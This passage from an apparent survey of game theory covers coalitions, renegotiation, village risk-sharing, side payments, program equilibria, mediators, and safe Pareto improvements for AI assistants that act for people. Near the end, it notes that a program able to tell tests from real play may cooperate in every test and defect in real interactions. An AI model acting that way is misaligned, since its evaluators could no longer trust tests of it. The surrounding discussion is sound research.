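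Externalities create a harder problem, because a contract does not protect a player from coalitions that others may form. Ray illustrates this with a failed partnership.

| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three alone | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Players 1 and 2 are partners | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 are partners | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Players 2 and 3 are partners | 0 | 10 | 10 |

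Suppose players 1 and 2 are already partners. All three players would be better off if the partnership ended and no new one formed. But players 2 and 3 would then become partners, and player 1 would get 6 for one round and 0 from then on. A patient player 1 therefore refuses to end the partnership. Players 2 and 3 could promise not to work together, but once player 1 has given up the old contract, they need only each other's consent to sign a new one.

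The players are stuck only because of where they started. If players 2 and 3 had started as partners, they would have stayed together, and no other arrangement would have been better for everyone. Hyndman and Ray show that patient players in a three-player game can always reach a lasting efficient outcome from at least one starting point, under a mild condition on how partners can divide their earnings.

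The proof is simplest when some player gets their highest payoff in a coalition with at least one other player. That coalition cannot change without the player's consent. With only three players, at most one is left outside, with nobody else to join. The player can therefore keep that payoff.

With four players, two outsiders can form a coalition of their own. Ray gives an example with four arrangements.

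| Arrangement | Players 1 and 2 | Players 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and 2 are partners | 4 each | 4 each |
| Everyone is alone | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only 3 and 4 are partners | 0 each | 10 each |
| Both pairs are partners | 2 each | 2 each |

When only players 1 and 2 are partners, all four players get 4 each, and all of them would prefer that everyone be alone. But if players 1 and 2 separate, players 3 and 4 can become partners and take 10 each. Players 1 and 2 would respond by becoming partners again, which leaves everyone with 2. Players 3 and 4 would then separate, which returns all four to 4 each.

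In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 foresee this and never separate. With a discount factor of 0.9 and each player equally likely to make the next proposal, separating would give them an average of about 3.70 per round, compared with 4 for staying together.

Hyndman and Ray prove that in some four-player games, patient players end up with an inefficient outcome from every starting point. The result holds for every equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current arrangement. If players can also respond to past behaviour, the threat of returning to 4 each forever can keep them at 5 each in this example.

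A contract could have the same effect. All four players could agree to stay single unless everyone consents to a change, which would give players 1 and 2 a veto over a partnership between players 3 and 4. Ray compares this to a clause that stops an executive from joining a competitor after leaving a firm. Such clauses usually expire after a few years, so they may only postpone the problem.

### Creating a problem in order to be paid to end it

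Payments between players could end the failed partnership. If player 1 releases player 2, player 1 loses 5 in every round while players 2 and 3 together gain 15. Players 2 and 3 can therefore pay player 1 enough in advance to agree to the release. But players may also leave an efficient arrangement in the hope of receiving such payments.

In *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, Gomes and Jehiel (2004) allow only what they call spot contracts, short-term deals in which players can pay one another but cannot sign contracts about future actions. In one example, three legislators choose among four policies by majority vote.

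| Policy | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

All three legislators prefer D to every other policy. But if they expected to return to D after any departure and then keep it, legislators 1 and 2 could vote for A, which would lower their joint payoff from 3.2 to 2.5 for one round. Legislator 3 would get nothing under A and would pay to bring D back.

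Moving from A to D raises the total payoff by 2.3. Whoever makes the proposal can claim all of this gain, and there is a two-thirds chance that legislator 1 or 2 will be that person. From the next round on, the pair can therefore expect an average of 2.5 + (2/3) × 2.3, or about 4.03 between them. Switching to A pays if

2.5(1 − δ) + 4.03δ > 3.2,

which is true when δ is above about 0.46. Less patient legislators would keep D. Patient ones cannot settle on it, and with a discount factor of 0.9 they cycle among A, B and C. Each then averages about 0.83 per round before payments, roughly half of what D would give them.

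A long-term contract would prevent this, because the legislators could adopt D permanently and agree on any payments at the start. Gomes and Jehiel think such contracts are unrealistic in politics, since legislators can rarely commit a future legislature. Requiring unanimity to abandon D would also work, because legislator 3 could block the move to A.

Without long-term contracts, players can also get stuck in an inefficient arrangement. In another example, any one of three people can own an asset. The total payoff is 7 if the first person owns it, 6 if the second does and 4 if the third does. The third person values the asset at 7, but owning it reduces the second person's payoff by 3. The second person refuses to sell to the first, who would resell to the third at a profit. The first person could promise not to resell, but a spot contract cannot enforce that promise.

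Spot contracts are enough for efficiency if the proposer can threaten anyone who refuses with the move that would hurt them most. But the threats fail if the recipients of the offer can coordinate their refusal.

When agreements can be undone, Gomes and Jehiel show that patient players are sure to settle on an efficient arrangement, whoever makes proposals, only if there is an efficient arrangement that players can't leave without the consent of anyone who would be made worse off. The starting arrangement doesn't affect how players fare in the long run. Gomes and Jehiel conclude that reformers should concentrate on the rules for changing arrangements and on what people can put in a contract.

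The table summarises the conditions for patient players to reach an efficient outcome.

| Type of agreement | Whose consent a change needs | Condition for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | No change is possible after signing | No group can gain by walking out, given how the others would regroup |
| Renegotiable, without externalities | Everyone whose coalition or agreed share changes | None beyond a willingness to help others at no cost |
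| Renegotiable, with externalities | The same people, but not outsiders who are harmed | A contract among all players can match any other arrangement, and they can share its gains freely |
| Spot contracts with payments | Depends on the institution, for example a majority | Nobody can be made worse off by a departure from the efficient arrangement that they did not approve |
| Temporary | Members of the new coalitions | No general guarantee |

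### When costly contracts help

The cost of writing contracts may improve the outcome of bargaining if free contracts would make it inefficient, though it can only do harm if the outcome would already be efficient. *When Transaction Costs Restore Efficiency* (Udvari, 2018) studies irreversible agreements whose members divide their earnings equally. Every coalition of two or more must pay for its contract, perhaps for a lawyer or someone to monitor compliance.

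Making contracts costly can discourage small groups from excluding others. Suppose any two of three players can earn 6, and all three can earn 8.5. If contracts are free, two players pair up and take 3 each, because including the third would reduce their shares to about 2.83. If a contract costs 1.5, each player gets 2.25 in a pair and about 2.33 in the grand coalition. The players now prefer to include everyone, and their total payoff, net of the contract cost, is 7 instead of 6.

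This works only if the third player adds enough. If all three together earned 8, the contract would have to cost more than 2 to change their decision. That would leave them with less than 6, which is less in total than they would have had with free contracts and a pair.

The cost of a contract can also stop free-riding. In the public-good example, a player can walk out and get 16 because the other two would still sign with each other, to get 7 each instead of 6. If a contract costs 3, those two would be left with only 5.5 each, so they would not sign. A player who walked out would then get only 6, so all three do better by signing together for 11 each. This raises their total from 30 to 33.

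If a government reduced the contracting cost from 3 to 1, free-riding would return. Two players could then sign and keep 6.5 each while the third took 16, for a total of 29. Udvari therefore warns against assuming that cheaper contracts always make people better off. The argument depends on agreements being irreversible. If the three players could renegotiate, they could get 12 each when contracts were free, and a fee of 3 would only reduce the total available to them.

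## 2003 onward: groups that deviate or renegotiate inside a lasting relationship

In many poor villages, households with good harvests help those with bad ones. No court enforces this arrangement, but it lasts because a household that refuses to help can expect no help later. However, several households with good harvests could together refuse to help the others and go on insuring one another.

Earlier theories barely covered such groups. Models of renegotiation mostly allowed a plan to change only if everyone agreed, and many had just two players. Coalition-proofness allows smaller groups to deviate, but its version for games with several stages is defined by working backwards from the last stage, so it doesn't fit a village where harvests continue with no fixed end.

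### Insurance groups that can split

In *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, Genicot and Ray (2003) studied identical villagers whose income each year is high or low by chance. Those with high incomes pay into a pool, and those with low incomes share it. A group is stable if it has a payment scheme that no stable subgroup would abandon. As with coalition-proofness, the definition builds up from single players to larger groups.

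In the simplest version, members with the same income always pay or receive the same amount. Suppose k of the n members have the high income h, and each of them owes a payment t. The scheme must satisfy

(1 − δ)u(h − t) + δv(n) ≥ (1 − δ)u(h) + δv(s)

for every stable group size s that is no larger than k and smaller than n. Here u is the benefit of consuming a given amount, and v is the average yearly benefit of belonging to a group of a given size. The left side is the value of paying and staying. The right side is the value of keeping the money this year and leaving for good with s − 1 others.

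Genicot and Ray prove that risk-sharing groups have a largest stable size when subgroups can leave together. If members could leave only one at a time, bigger groups would always be better, because they spread risk more widely and any size larger than a stable one would also be stable.

To see why, suppose there were no limit on the size of stable groups. Each extra member adds less insurance than the last, so some stable size, say 50, would already provide nearly all the insurance that any larger stable group could. If 50 members of a larger group had good harvests, they could leave together and lose almost nothing, so the group could ask them for only tiny payments. In a very large group, at least 50 members have good harvests almost every year, so the group would hardly ever share much and its members would be little better off than alone. They would do better in a group of 50, so the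 very large group could not be stable.

The limit can be severe. In one calculation, ten people each have an income of 3 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise, and a discount factor of 0.83. If people could leave only one at a time, all ten could stay together and obtain 85% of the gain from perfect insurance. When subgroups can leave, the only stable groups are pairs and trios, and a trio obtains 38%. Genicot and Ray expect the ten to split into three trios and one person alone, for an average of 34%.

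More risk can also make groups smaller. In a community of three, moderate risk makes the trio stable because a pair provides too little insurance to hold together. At higher risk, pairs become stable too, and eventually attractive enough to break up the trio. At still higher risk, the trio becomes stable again.

Treating members unequally can make a larger group stable. Suppose three people each earn either 3.1 or 1.9. If people with the same income must pay the same, only pairs are stable. But when two of the three have high incomes, the group can pick one at random to pay 0.33 and ask the other for only 0.13. The one who pays less does not want to leave, and the other is not willing to leave without a partner. Even if groups can use any such scheme, including one that depends on past payments, there is still a largest stable size.

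Genicot and Ray don't let deviators recruit people from outside their group. They point out that allowing this can lead to a contradiction. Suppose no pair was stable because any member could always leave for a third person. Then the new pair would not last either, so the member would have a reason to stay.

There is some evidence that people insure one another in small groups. Bold and Broer, in *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, compared the theory with data on households in rural India. The largest groups the theory allows are much smaller than a typical village, and it predicts a realistic amount of insurance. It also correctly predicts that consumption responds about equally to rises and falls in income, whereas the alternative models predict a strong asymmetry. However, groups may also stay small because partnerships take effort to maintain. Researchers who found that farmers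 in Pakistan's Punjab traded water within small clusters preferred that explanation.

### Coalitions that can plan only one round

Genicot and Ray's deviators leave permanently and choose a new scheme for themselves. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, give deviators less control over the future. Any coalition can act together in the current round, but its members cannot commit to what they will do afterwards, and they cannot change what everyone expects to happen next. A plan is a *perfect coalitional equilibrium* if, after every possible history, no coalition has a joint action a′ such that

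(1 − δ)vᵢ(a′) + δUᵢ(after a′) > Uᵢ(no deviation) for every member i.

Here vᵢ is player i's payoff in the current round, and Uᵢ is player i's expected average payoff under the plan. The plan's response to a deviation can depend on which coalition deviated.

Suppose Ann, Bella and Carol have a room that only two can share. Each gets 1 from living alone, 3 from living with her favourite and 2 from living with the other. Ann's favourite is Bella, Bella's is Carol and Carol's is Ann. If they choose only once, no arrangement is stable. If Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella would rather share with Carol, and Carol would rather share with Bella than live alone.

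If they choose again every month, Ann and Bella can stay together. The plan is that if Bella moves in with Carol, Carol will live with Ann from the next month on, and Bella will be alone. Bella would get 3 once and 1 from then on, which averages 3(1 − δ) + δ. This is no more than the 2 she gets with Ann if δ is at least 1/2. Carol is not punished and even ends up with her favourite roommate, but she cannot carry out the deviation without Bella.

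Ali and Liu apply the same idea more generally. For each coalition that might deviate, the plan names one member as a scapegoat. If the coalition deviates, the other players punish the scapegoat as if that player had deviated alone, and pardon the rest. Deterring one member is enough because a coalition needs the consent of all its members.

With this method they prove a folk theorem for coalitions. If everyone can see what happens in each round and no two players have perfectly aligned interests, allowing groups to deviate rules out none of the payoffs that sufficiently patient players could sustain when only individuals could deviate.

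The exception is a coalition whose members' payoffs always rise and fall together in fixed proportions. Nobody can punish one of them without punishing the others, so they always get at least as much as they could secure as a single player. If two players get 1 each when they coordinate and 0 each otherwise, they must coordinate in every round. But if their interests differ even slightly, some equilibria leave patient players with payoffs close to 0. This result depends on the assumption that the players cannot agree on a better future.

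Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma fails Ali and Liu's test. During the punishment, both players could gain by cooperating for one round, even if they expected to defect again afterwards. Penance passes because the victim gets 3 while the cheat makes amends, so the victim has no reason to join a deviation.

### A coalition-proof version, and Greenberg's standards

The objection to grim trigger assumes that the two players can hold each other to cooperation for one round, even though each would gain by defecting. Ali and Liu therefore also define a *perfect coalition-proof equilibrium*, in which a joint deviation must pass the coalition-proof test within the round. Grim trigger meets this definition when δ is at least 1/3, because two players who tried to cooperate during the punishment would each want to defect.

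Every perfect coalitional equilibrium is also a perfect coalition-proof equilibrium, and as players become very patient, the two concepts allow the same payoffs. Unlike the 1987 definition of perfect coalition-proofness, this version of coalition-proofness doesn't require the game to have a last stage. But it gives coalitions less power, because they can no longer replace the rest of the plan.

A second paper connects the theory to work by Greenberg, who in 1989 proposed judging repeated games by a "standard of behaviour", a set of acceptable paths of play. A coalition objects to a path only if it has a deviation that would benefit all its members whichever acceptable path followed. A standard is stable if it contains exactly the paths that no coalition objects to. Greenberg showed that when only individuals can deviate, the largest stable standard that stays the same after every history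 consists of the subgame-perfect paths. He suggested a version for coalitions but proved no general result about it.

In April 2026, Ali and Liu proved in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* that, at every discount factor, the largest conservative stable standard of behavior for coalitions consists of the paths of perfect coalitional equilibria. Greenberg's deviators fear the worst acceptable outcome, while Ali and Liu's know exactly what will follow. The two approaches give the same paths because, if fear of some acceptable path would stop one member from joining a deviation, a plan can specify that path as the punishment.

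### Public and secret side payments

Side payments let coalition members who gain from a deviation compensate those who lose. Ali and Liu find that whether this makes coalitions harder to deter depends on who can see the payments.

In their example, a firm can buy everything it needs from either of two suppliers, and the three can produce a surplus of 10 in every round. If they deal only once, the firm keeps all 10, because it can threaten to buy from just one supplier. If they meet repeatedly with a discount factor of 2/3, and agree that the firm gets 4 and each supplier gets 3 in every round, the agreement is worth 12 to the firm and 9 to each supplier over all rounds.

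Now the firm and supplier 1 consider a deal that excludes supplier 2. If everyone can see how they divide the 10, the response can depend on the firm's share.

- If the firm takes 4 or more, it keeps the whole surplus in every later round. Supplier 1 gets at most 6 now and nothing afterwards, which is less than 9, and so refuses.
- If the firm takes less than 4, everyone ignores the deal and returns to the agreement. The firm loses money in this round and gains nothing later, so it refuses.

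If supplier 2 can see that the other two have made a deal but not how they divided the money, the response cannot depend on the division. If any such deal leads to the firm keeping everything from the next round onward, the firm can give supplier 1 the whole 10 today.

| | Firm | Supplier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 12 | 9 |
| Secret deal that gives supplier 1 all of today's 10 | 20 | 10 |

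Both gain. Nor would it help to ignore secret deals, since the firm could take 6 today and leave supplier 1 with 4.

No response works. Let w be the lowest average total per round to which any equilibrium can hold the firm and supplier 1. By dealing with each other, they can share 10 now and expect at least w per round afterwards. Any equilibrium must therefore give them at least 10(1 − δ) + δw, so w is at least 10. The same is true of the firm and supplier 2. Since all three together share only 10 per round, both suppliers get nothing, however patient the three are.

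Ali and Liu prove a general theorem for each case. If all payments are public, patient players can sustain any feasible division that gives each player more than their individual floor. This holds even for players whose interests would otherwise be perfectly aligned, because payments make it possible to punish one without punishing the other. If some coalitions can pay their members secretly, each of those coalitions gets at least the total it could secure as a single player, at any discount factor. In this case, patient players can sustain any feasible division that gives every individual and every such coalition more than its floor.

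This matters for rules on pay transparency. If only a firm and its workers know their wages, repeated play sustains no outcomes outside the core of a single round. When workers are plentiful, competition drives their pay down to almost nothing. Public wages would let workers bargain collectively, since they could see who had accepted a tempting offer and stop cooperating. But when workers are scarce, secrecy keeps wages high, and firms could use public wages to collude.

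Secret payments can also concentrate political power. Suppose three players divide a dollar in every round, and changing the division requires the consent of player 1 and at least one other player. Equal shares can last if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3, because a player who helps player 1 change the division gets at most one dollar, in a single round. If player 1 can secretly pay either of the others, player 1 takes everything.

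### A coalition whose agreements guide outsiders

In Ali and Liu's theory, coalitions can deviate but not renegotiate the plan. Miller and Watson (2025), in the preliminary draft *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, study one fixed coalition whose members, the insiders, may get a chance to renegotiate at the start of each round. Nothing enforces their agreement, and their power comes only from coordination. Once they choose a plan, all players, including the outsiders, expect one another to follow it, as long as no single player would gain by deviating. At the Copenhagen climate summit, for instance, five countries negotiated an accord in secret and then persuaded most others to make pledges under it.

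Insiders can reward and punish one another in later rounds, provided that the punishments are weakly renegotiation-proof among the insiders alone.

Promises to outsiders are less reliable. Suppose the insiders promise to make larger emissions cuts next year if an outside country cuts its emissions this year. By the time they meet again, the country has made its cut, so they choose whatever plan is best for themselves. They would also drop a threat if carrying it out would hurt them. An outsider therefore has no reason to believe a promise or threat that extends beyond the next renegotiation.

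This would not follow if rewarding the outsider and punishing it were equally good for the insiders, but Miller and Watson show that common assumptions about costs rule that out. Two plans that gave the insiders the same total but treated the outsider differently would require different levels of effort. Because each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, the insiders would do better with levels halfway between the two.

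If the insiders can renegotiate in every round, they must pay an outsider in the round when the outsider acts. They pay after seeing what the outsider has done, and an insider who refuses to contribute does worse in later negotiations. A lasting agreement among the insiders thus supports a series of one-round deals with outsiders. If the insiders can renegotiate less often, promises about later rounds can also motivate outsiders.

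Miller and Watson call their full theory *coalition-directed contractual equilibrium*. It extends their earlier contractual equilibrium to a coalition of only some of the players, whose members bargain to maximise their own total payoff rather than everyone's. What members stand to lose in future negotiations limits how much they can be relied on to pay or do now. They must divide this capacity between motivating one another and paying outsiders.

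### Why outsiders do more

Miller and Watson apply the theory to three identical countries, two of which form the coalition. Each unit of effort to cut emissions is worth 1 to every country, and a country that makes an effort of a bears a cost of a². The two members have equal bargaining power and renegotiate in every round. These are the results for two discount factors.

| | No agreement | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.75 |
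|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each insider | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Effort of the outsider | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Total payment to the outsider | 0 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Net payoff of each insider | 1.25 | 1.78 | 2 |
| Net payoff of the outsider | 1.25 | 1.71 | 2.25 |

The outsider makes more effort than an insider in both cases. When δ is 0.75, an insider stops at an effort of 1, where a little more would cost 2 per unit, because a unit is worth 2 to the two insiders together and they ignore its value to the third country. The outsider's effort is 1.5, where a little more would cost 3 per unit. This reflects the benefit to all three countries, since the outsider gains 1 from each unit and the insiders cover the other 2.

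Miller and Watson write that insiders also earn more than outsiders, but in this example that is true only when δ is below 4/7. The payment leaves the outsider exactly as well off as if it had made an effort of 0.5 and received nothing. Impatient insiders cannot sustain much effort, so an outsider gains little by free-riding on them. Patient insiders sustain more, which makes it better to be outside, as in Barrett's climate treaties.

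Even so, the coalition might grow. When δ is 0.75, all three countries could join, each making an effort of 1.5 and earning 2.25. The outsider would lose nothing by joining, and the insiders would gain. Miller and Watson leave open whether a coalition would generally expand to include everyone.

### What a coalition can commit to

The theories differ in how far ahead a coalition can plan.

| Theory | Who can deviate or renegotiate | What they can settle together |
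|---|---|---|
| Strong equilibrium | Any coalition | Everything its members will do from then on |
| Genicot and Ray | Part of an existing group | A permanent split and a new scheme that its members will want to keep |
| Perfect coalitional equilibrium | Any coalition | Its actions and payments in the current round |
| Perfect coalition-proof equilibrium | Any coalition | Actions in the current round that no smaller group within it could credibly change |
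| Miller and Watson | One fixed coalition | A self-enforcing plan for everyone, until the next renegotiation |

This explains why Genicot and Ray find that subgroups severely limit cooperation, while Ali and Liu find that they hardly matter when players are patient and payments are public. Suppose several villagers with good harvests stop paying into the pool. In Genicot and Ray's theory, they can keep insuring one another, so they lose little by leaving. In Ali and Liu's, the plan can make one of them a scapegoat whom nobody will insure, not even the others who left. That threat is plausible if the villagers acted together only once and cannot plan together again. It is much less plausible if they are relatives or neighbours who can agree to ignore it.

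## 2004 onward: commitments made by programs and mediators

Neighbours who threaten to stop helping someone can later agree not to carry out the threat, unless they have handed the decision to a computer program they cannot change. People can also use a program to make a promise that depends on what another party has promised, without needing a court to check whether either promise is kept.

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and every program can read the others' code before it acts. In a *program equilibrium*, no player can gain by submitting a different program.

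Suppose both players in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium however patient the players are, even though they meet only once. It is also a strong equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, since no outcome gives both players more than 2.

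Programs can support lopsided agreements too. A program matched with its copy might cooperate with probability 2/3 when it acts for the first player, and always when it acts for the second. The players then average 7/3 and 1, like the players in the repeated game who took unequal turns. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as nobody gets less than their floor. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

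### Programs that run one another

Exact matching is fragile because two programs with the same purpose will defect against each other if one programmer adds a blank line. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed replacing it with a simple program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other player's program and copies the result.

If both players submit this program, each run may start another, but eventually one cooperates without doing so. The earlier runs copy it, so both players cooperate. When ε is 0.1, each player's program starts a chain of nine simulations on average.

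Now suppose one player submits a program that cooperates with probability q. The other program will cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In this game a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, so the first player expects

3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

As long as ε is at most 2/3, no value of q does better than q = 1 (always cooperating). Equivalently, the chance 1 − ε that the simulations continue must be at least 1/3, which is also the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger works. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain this resemblance in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by comparing the chain of simulations to an imaginary repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round.

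With three players, if each program runs the other two, the programs may never finish. Each could instead run one of the others, chosen at random, but then it might not identify who was to blame for a defection. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three players get 6 each if they all cooperate, and player 2 can get 11 by defecting alone. To deter this, player 3 must defect as well, and player 1 must take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3, which leaves player 2 with 5. If player 1's program runs only player 2's program and finds a defection, it cannot determine whether player 2 defected first or was responding to player 3.

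Their solution gives all the programs the same random sequence, which determines how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. Each program runs every program, including itself, for each of those rounds and then responds to the whole history. The players can then sustain any feasible payoffs above their floors. Without shared randomness, simulation can still sustain cooperation in this example, but it cannot sustain everything that exact matching can.

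Other programs cooperate only if they find a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with them. Two of these also cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate, which would be true if they could prove it, because they would then both cooperate. However, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, even though running one is easy.

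### A mediator that acts for its clients

A mediator is a device that players can authorise to act for them, and its actions depend on which players have authorised it. The players need to know how the mediator works, but they don't have to read one another's code.

Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. If both players authorise the mediator, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. With the payoffs used here, the game becomes:

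| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Authorise** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Authorising the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also authorises it. A player therefore needs to trust only the mediator, not the opponent. Both players authorising the mediator is a strong equilibrium, which the original game lacks.

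A mediator can also share out an unpleasant task. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues describe such a case in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, shown here with illustrative numbers. Four people must each run a job on one of two machines. The slow machine always takes 1.2 minutes. The fast one takes 1 minute if all four use it and no time if fewer do. Each person does better on the fast machine whatever the others do, so all four use it and wait 1 minute.

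If all four authorise a mediator, it picks one of them at random for the slow machine, and the average wait falls to 0.3 minutes. If anyone refuses, the mediator sends those who did authorise it to the fast machine. Two people who refuse then wait at least 0.6 minutes each on average, and three who refuse wait at least 0.4. No coalition can gain by refusing, even if its members compensate one another.

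Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz proved two general results about symmetric games, in which everyone has the same options and payoffs do not depend on who the players are. The first is that if the core is nonempty, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff in a way that leaves no coalition able to gain by deviating. In these games, the core is nonempty when no smaller coalition can secure more per member than the whole group can. The job-sharing game meets this condition.

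The second result covers coalitions of at most k players. A mediator can achieve the highest total payoff without giving any such coalition a reason to deviate if the number of players is divisible by k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1. For coalitions of at most two, the condition is that the number of players is even. Suppose players choose among ten rooms, and anyone who shares a room with exactly one other person earns 3, while everyone else earns 0. With four players, a mediator can form two pairs and give everyone 3. With three, it can form only one pair, so if it treats the players equally, each averages at most 2. Any two could do better by refusing the mediator and choosing a room together at random. The third would choose the same room only one time in ten, so the two would average 2.7 each.

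The same reasoning works for larger coalitions. If a coalition's size divides the number of players, the players can be split into groups of that size, so the best total gives each player at least what such a coalition could secure per member. When k! divides the number of players, so does every size up to k. Tennenholtz notes that Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so in a symmetric game a mediator could protect it against coalitions of up to five. If k! does not divide the number of players, protection may or may not be possible.

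Mediators can do less when players differ. Davis and colleagues show that if two jobs differ in size and each machine's delay is proportional to its load, even the best mediator may leave overall delay 21% above the minimum. This is true even if only individuals, not groups, can refuse the mediator.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, recommend mediation for AI agents that act for different people. They argue that when each designer builds an agent to serve its own client, the result can be bad for all the clients.

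### Giving conspirators a reason to betray each other

In *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) protect agreements by giving players new actions instead of a mediator. In their example, three pirates share 300 coins. If exactly two defect, those two take 150 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each pirate gets 100. It is a Nash equilibrium for all three to cooperate, but two pirates can gain by defecting together.

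Now suppose pirates can also choose to betray. If one pirate defects, another betrays and the third cooperates, the betrayer takes all 300 coins. Two pirates who plan to defect together can no longer rely on each other, since either could get 300 instead of 150 by betraying the other. Universal cooperation is now *semi-strong*, which means that whenever a joint deviation benefits all its members, at least one of them would gain by deviating again alone. This is stricter than coalition-proofness, under which a joint deviation can also be ruled out because a smaller group of two or more might deviate again.

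Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can make any Nash equilibrium semi-strong in this way, provided payoffs are bounded. If the agreed plan involves no randomising, letting players report one another is enough. A lone reporter who catches a deviator gets more than any payoff in the original game. The deviator gets less than any original payoff, as does a player who makes a false report. If the plan involves randomising, a single action does not reveal whether a player has deviated, so players instead bet on what the others will do.

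When players have no private information, or when their private information is independent, the original equilibrium is also at least as good for everyone as any other equilibrium of the enlarged game. Nobody needs to use the new actions in equilibrium, but the designer must be able to attach any rewards and penalties to them. The deviators must also be unable to make binding agreements, because two pirates who signed an enforceable pact to defect could not betray each other.

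A mediator can protect the pirates against such pacts without changing any payoffs. It cooperates for its clients if it has two or three, and defects if it has only one. Suppose two pirates refuse the mediator. If both defect, all three pirates defect and get 100 each. If only one of the two defects, that pirate and the mediator's client get 150 each, and the other gets nothing. The two who refuse never get more than 200 in total, so they cannot both gain.

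### Programs that renegotiate before they act

Two programs can fail to coordinate even when each can read the other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the second, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. This can happen because each person may expect the other's assistant to give way, and so submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot.

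A renegotiation program contains a default program for such situations and a rule for replacing bad outcomes. It works in four steps:

1. Check whether the other program can also renegotiate.
2. If it can, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, carry out this player's part of the improvement.
4. Otherwise, follow the default.

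If both rules replace a clash with the third slot, the two people get 1 each instead of 0. This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves nobody worse off whatever the defaults would have done. The idea comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Two countries that would otherwise fight over territory could tell their negotiators to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war.

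In a repeated game, players renegotiate after someone breaks an agreement. Renegotiation programs instead revise the plan before anyone acts, so there is no punishment to cancel.

Players might still refuse to renegotiate for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players will prefer some renegotiation program if they are certain that others won't punish them for using one, and if they break ties in expected payoff by choosing the option with more chances to coordinate. Under similar assumptions, each player can secure at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 each. A coin toss between the first two slots would give each player an average of 2, but the theory does not guarantee that they will agree to it.

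The improvement is certain only if the defaults stay the same. Once a clash leads to the third slot, a person who insists on their favourite gets at least 1, and a person who gives way gets at most 1. Both may therefore insist and get 1 each, when one of them might otherwise have got 3.

### When programs see only part of the code

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players agree to submit readable programs and that each program can read the others exactly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when programs have less information about one another.

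A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always switch to a program that takes any action they want but that the opponent's program can't distinguish from the original, so its response stays the same. If both players can do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomising are the original game's Nash equilibria without randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection, because a player who expects cooperation can get 3 instead of 2 by submitting a lookalike program that defects.

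Testing a program does not necessarily solve this problem, because a program that can distinguish tests from real interactions may cooperate in every test and defect in the real ones.

Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs and the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as above. Each program received partial information about which of the eight it was facing. Transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, measured how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity this information removed. A program cooperated if the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with reached a set level, called its caution.

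At each level of caution from 0.5 upward, full cooperation became possible once transparency reached a sharp threshold. When caution was 0.8 and the information concerned the opponent's behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. When caution was 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

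Mutual defection remained an equilibrium even with full transparency, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. All populations above the threshold ended in full cooperation, and none below it did.

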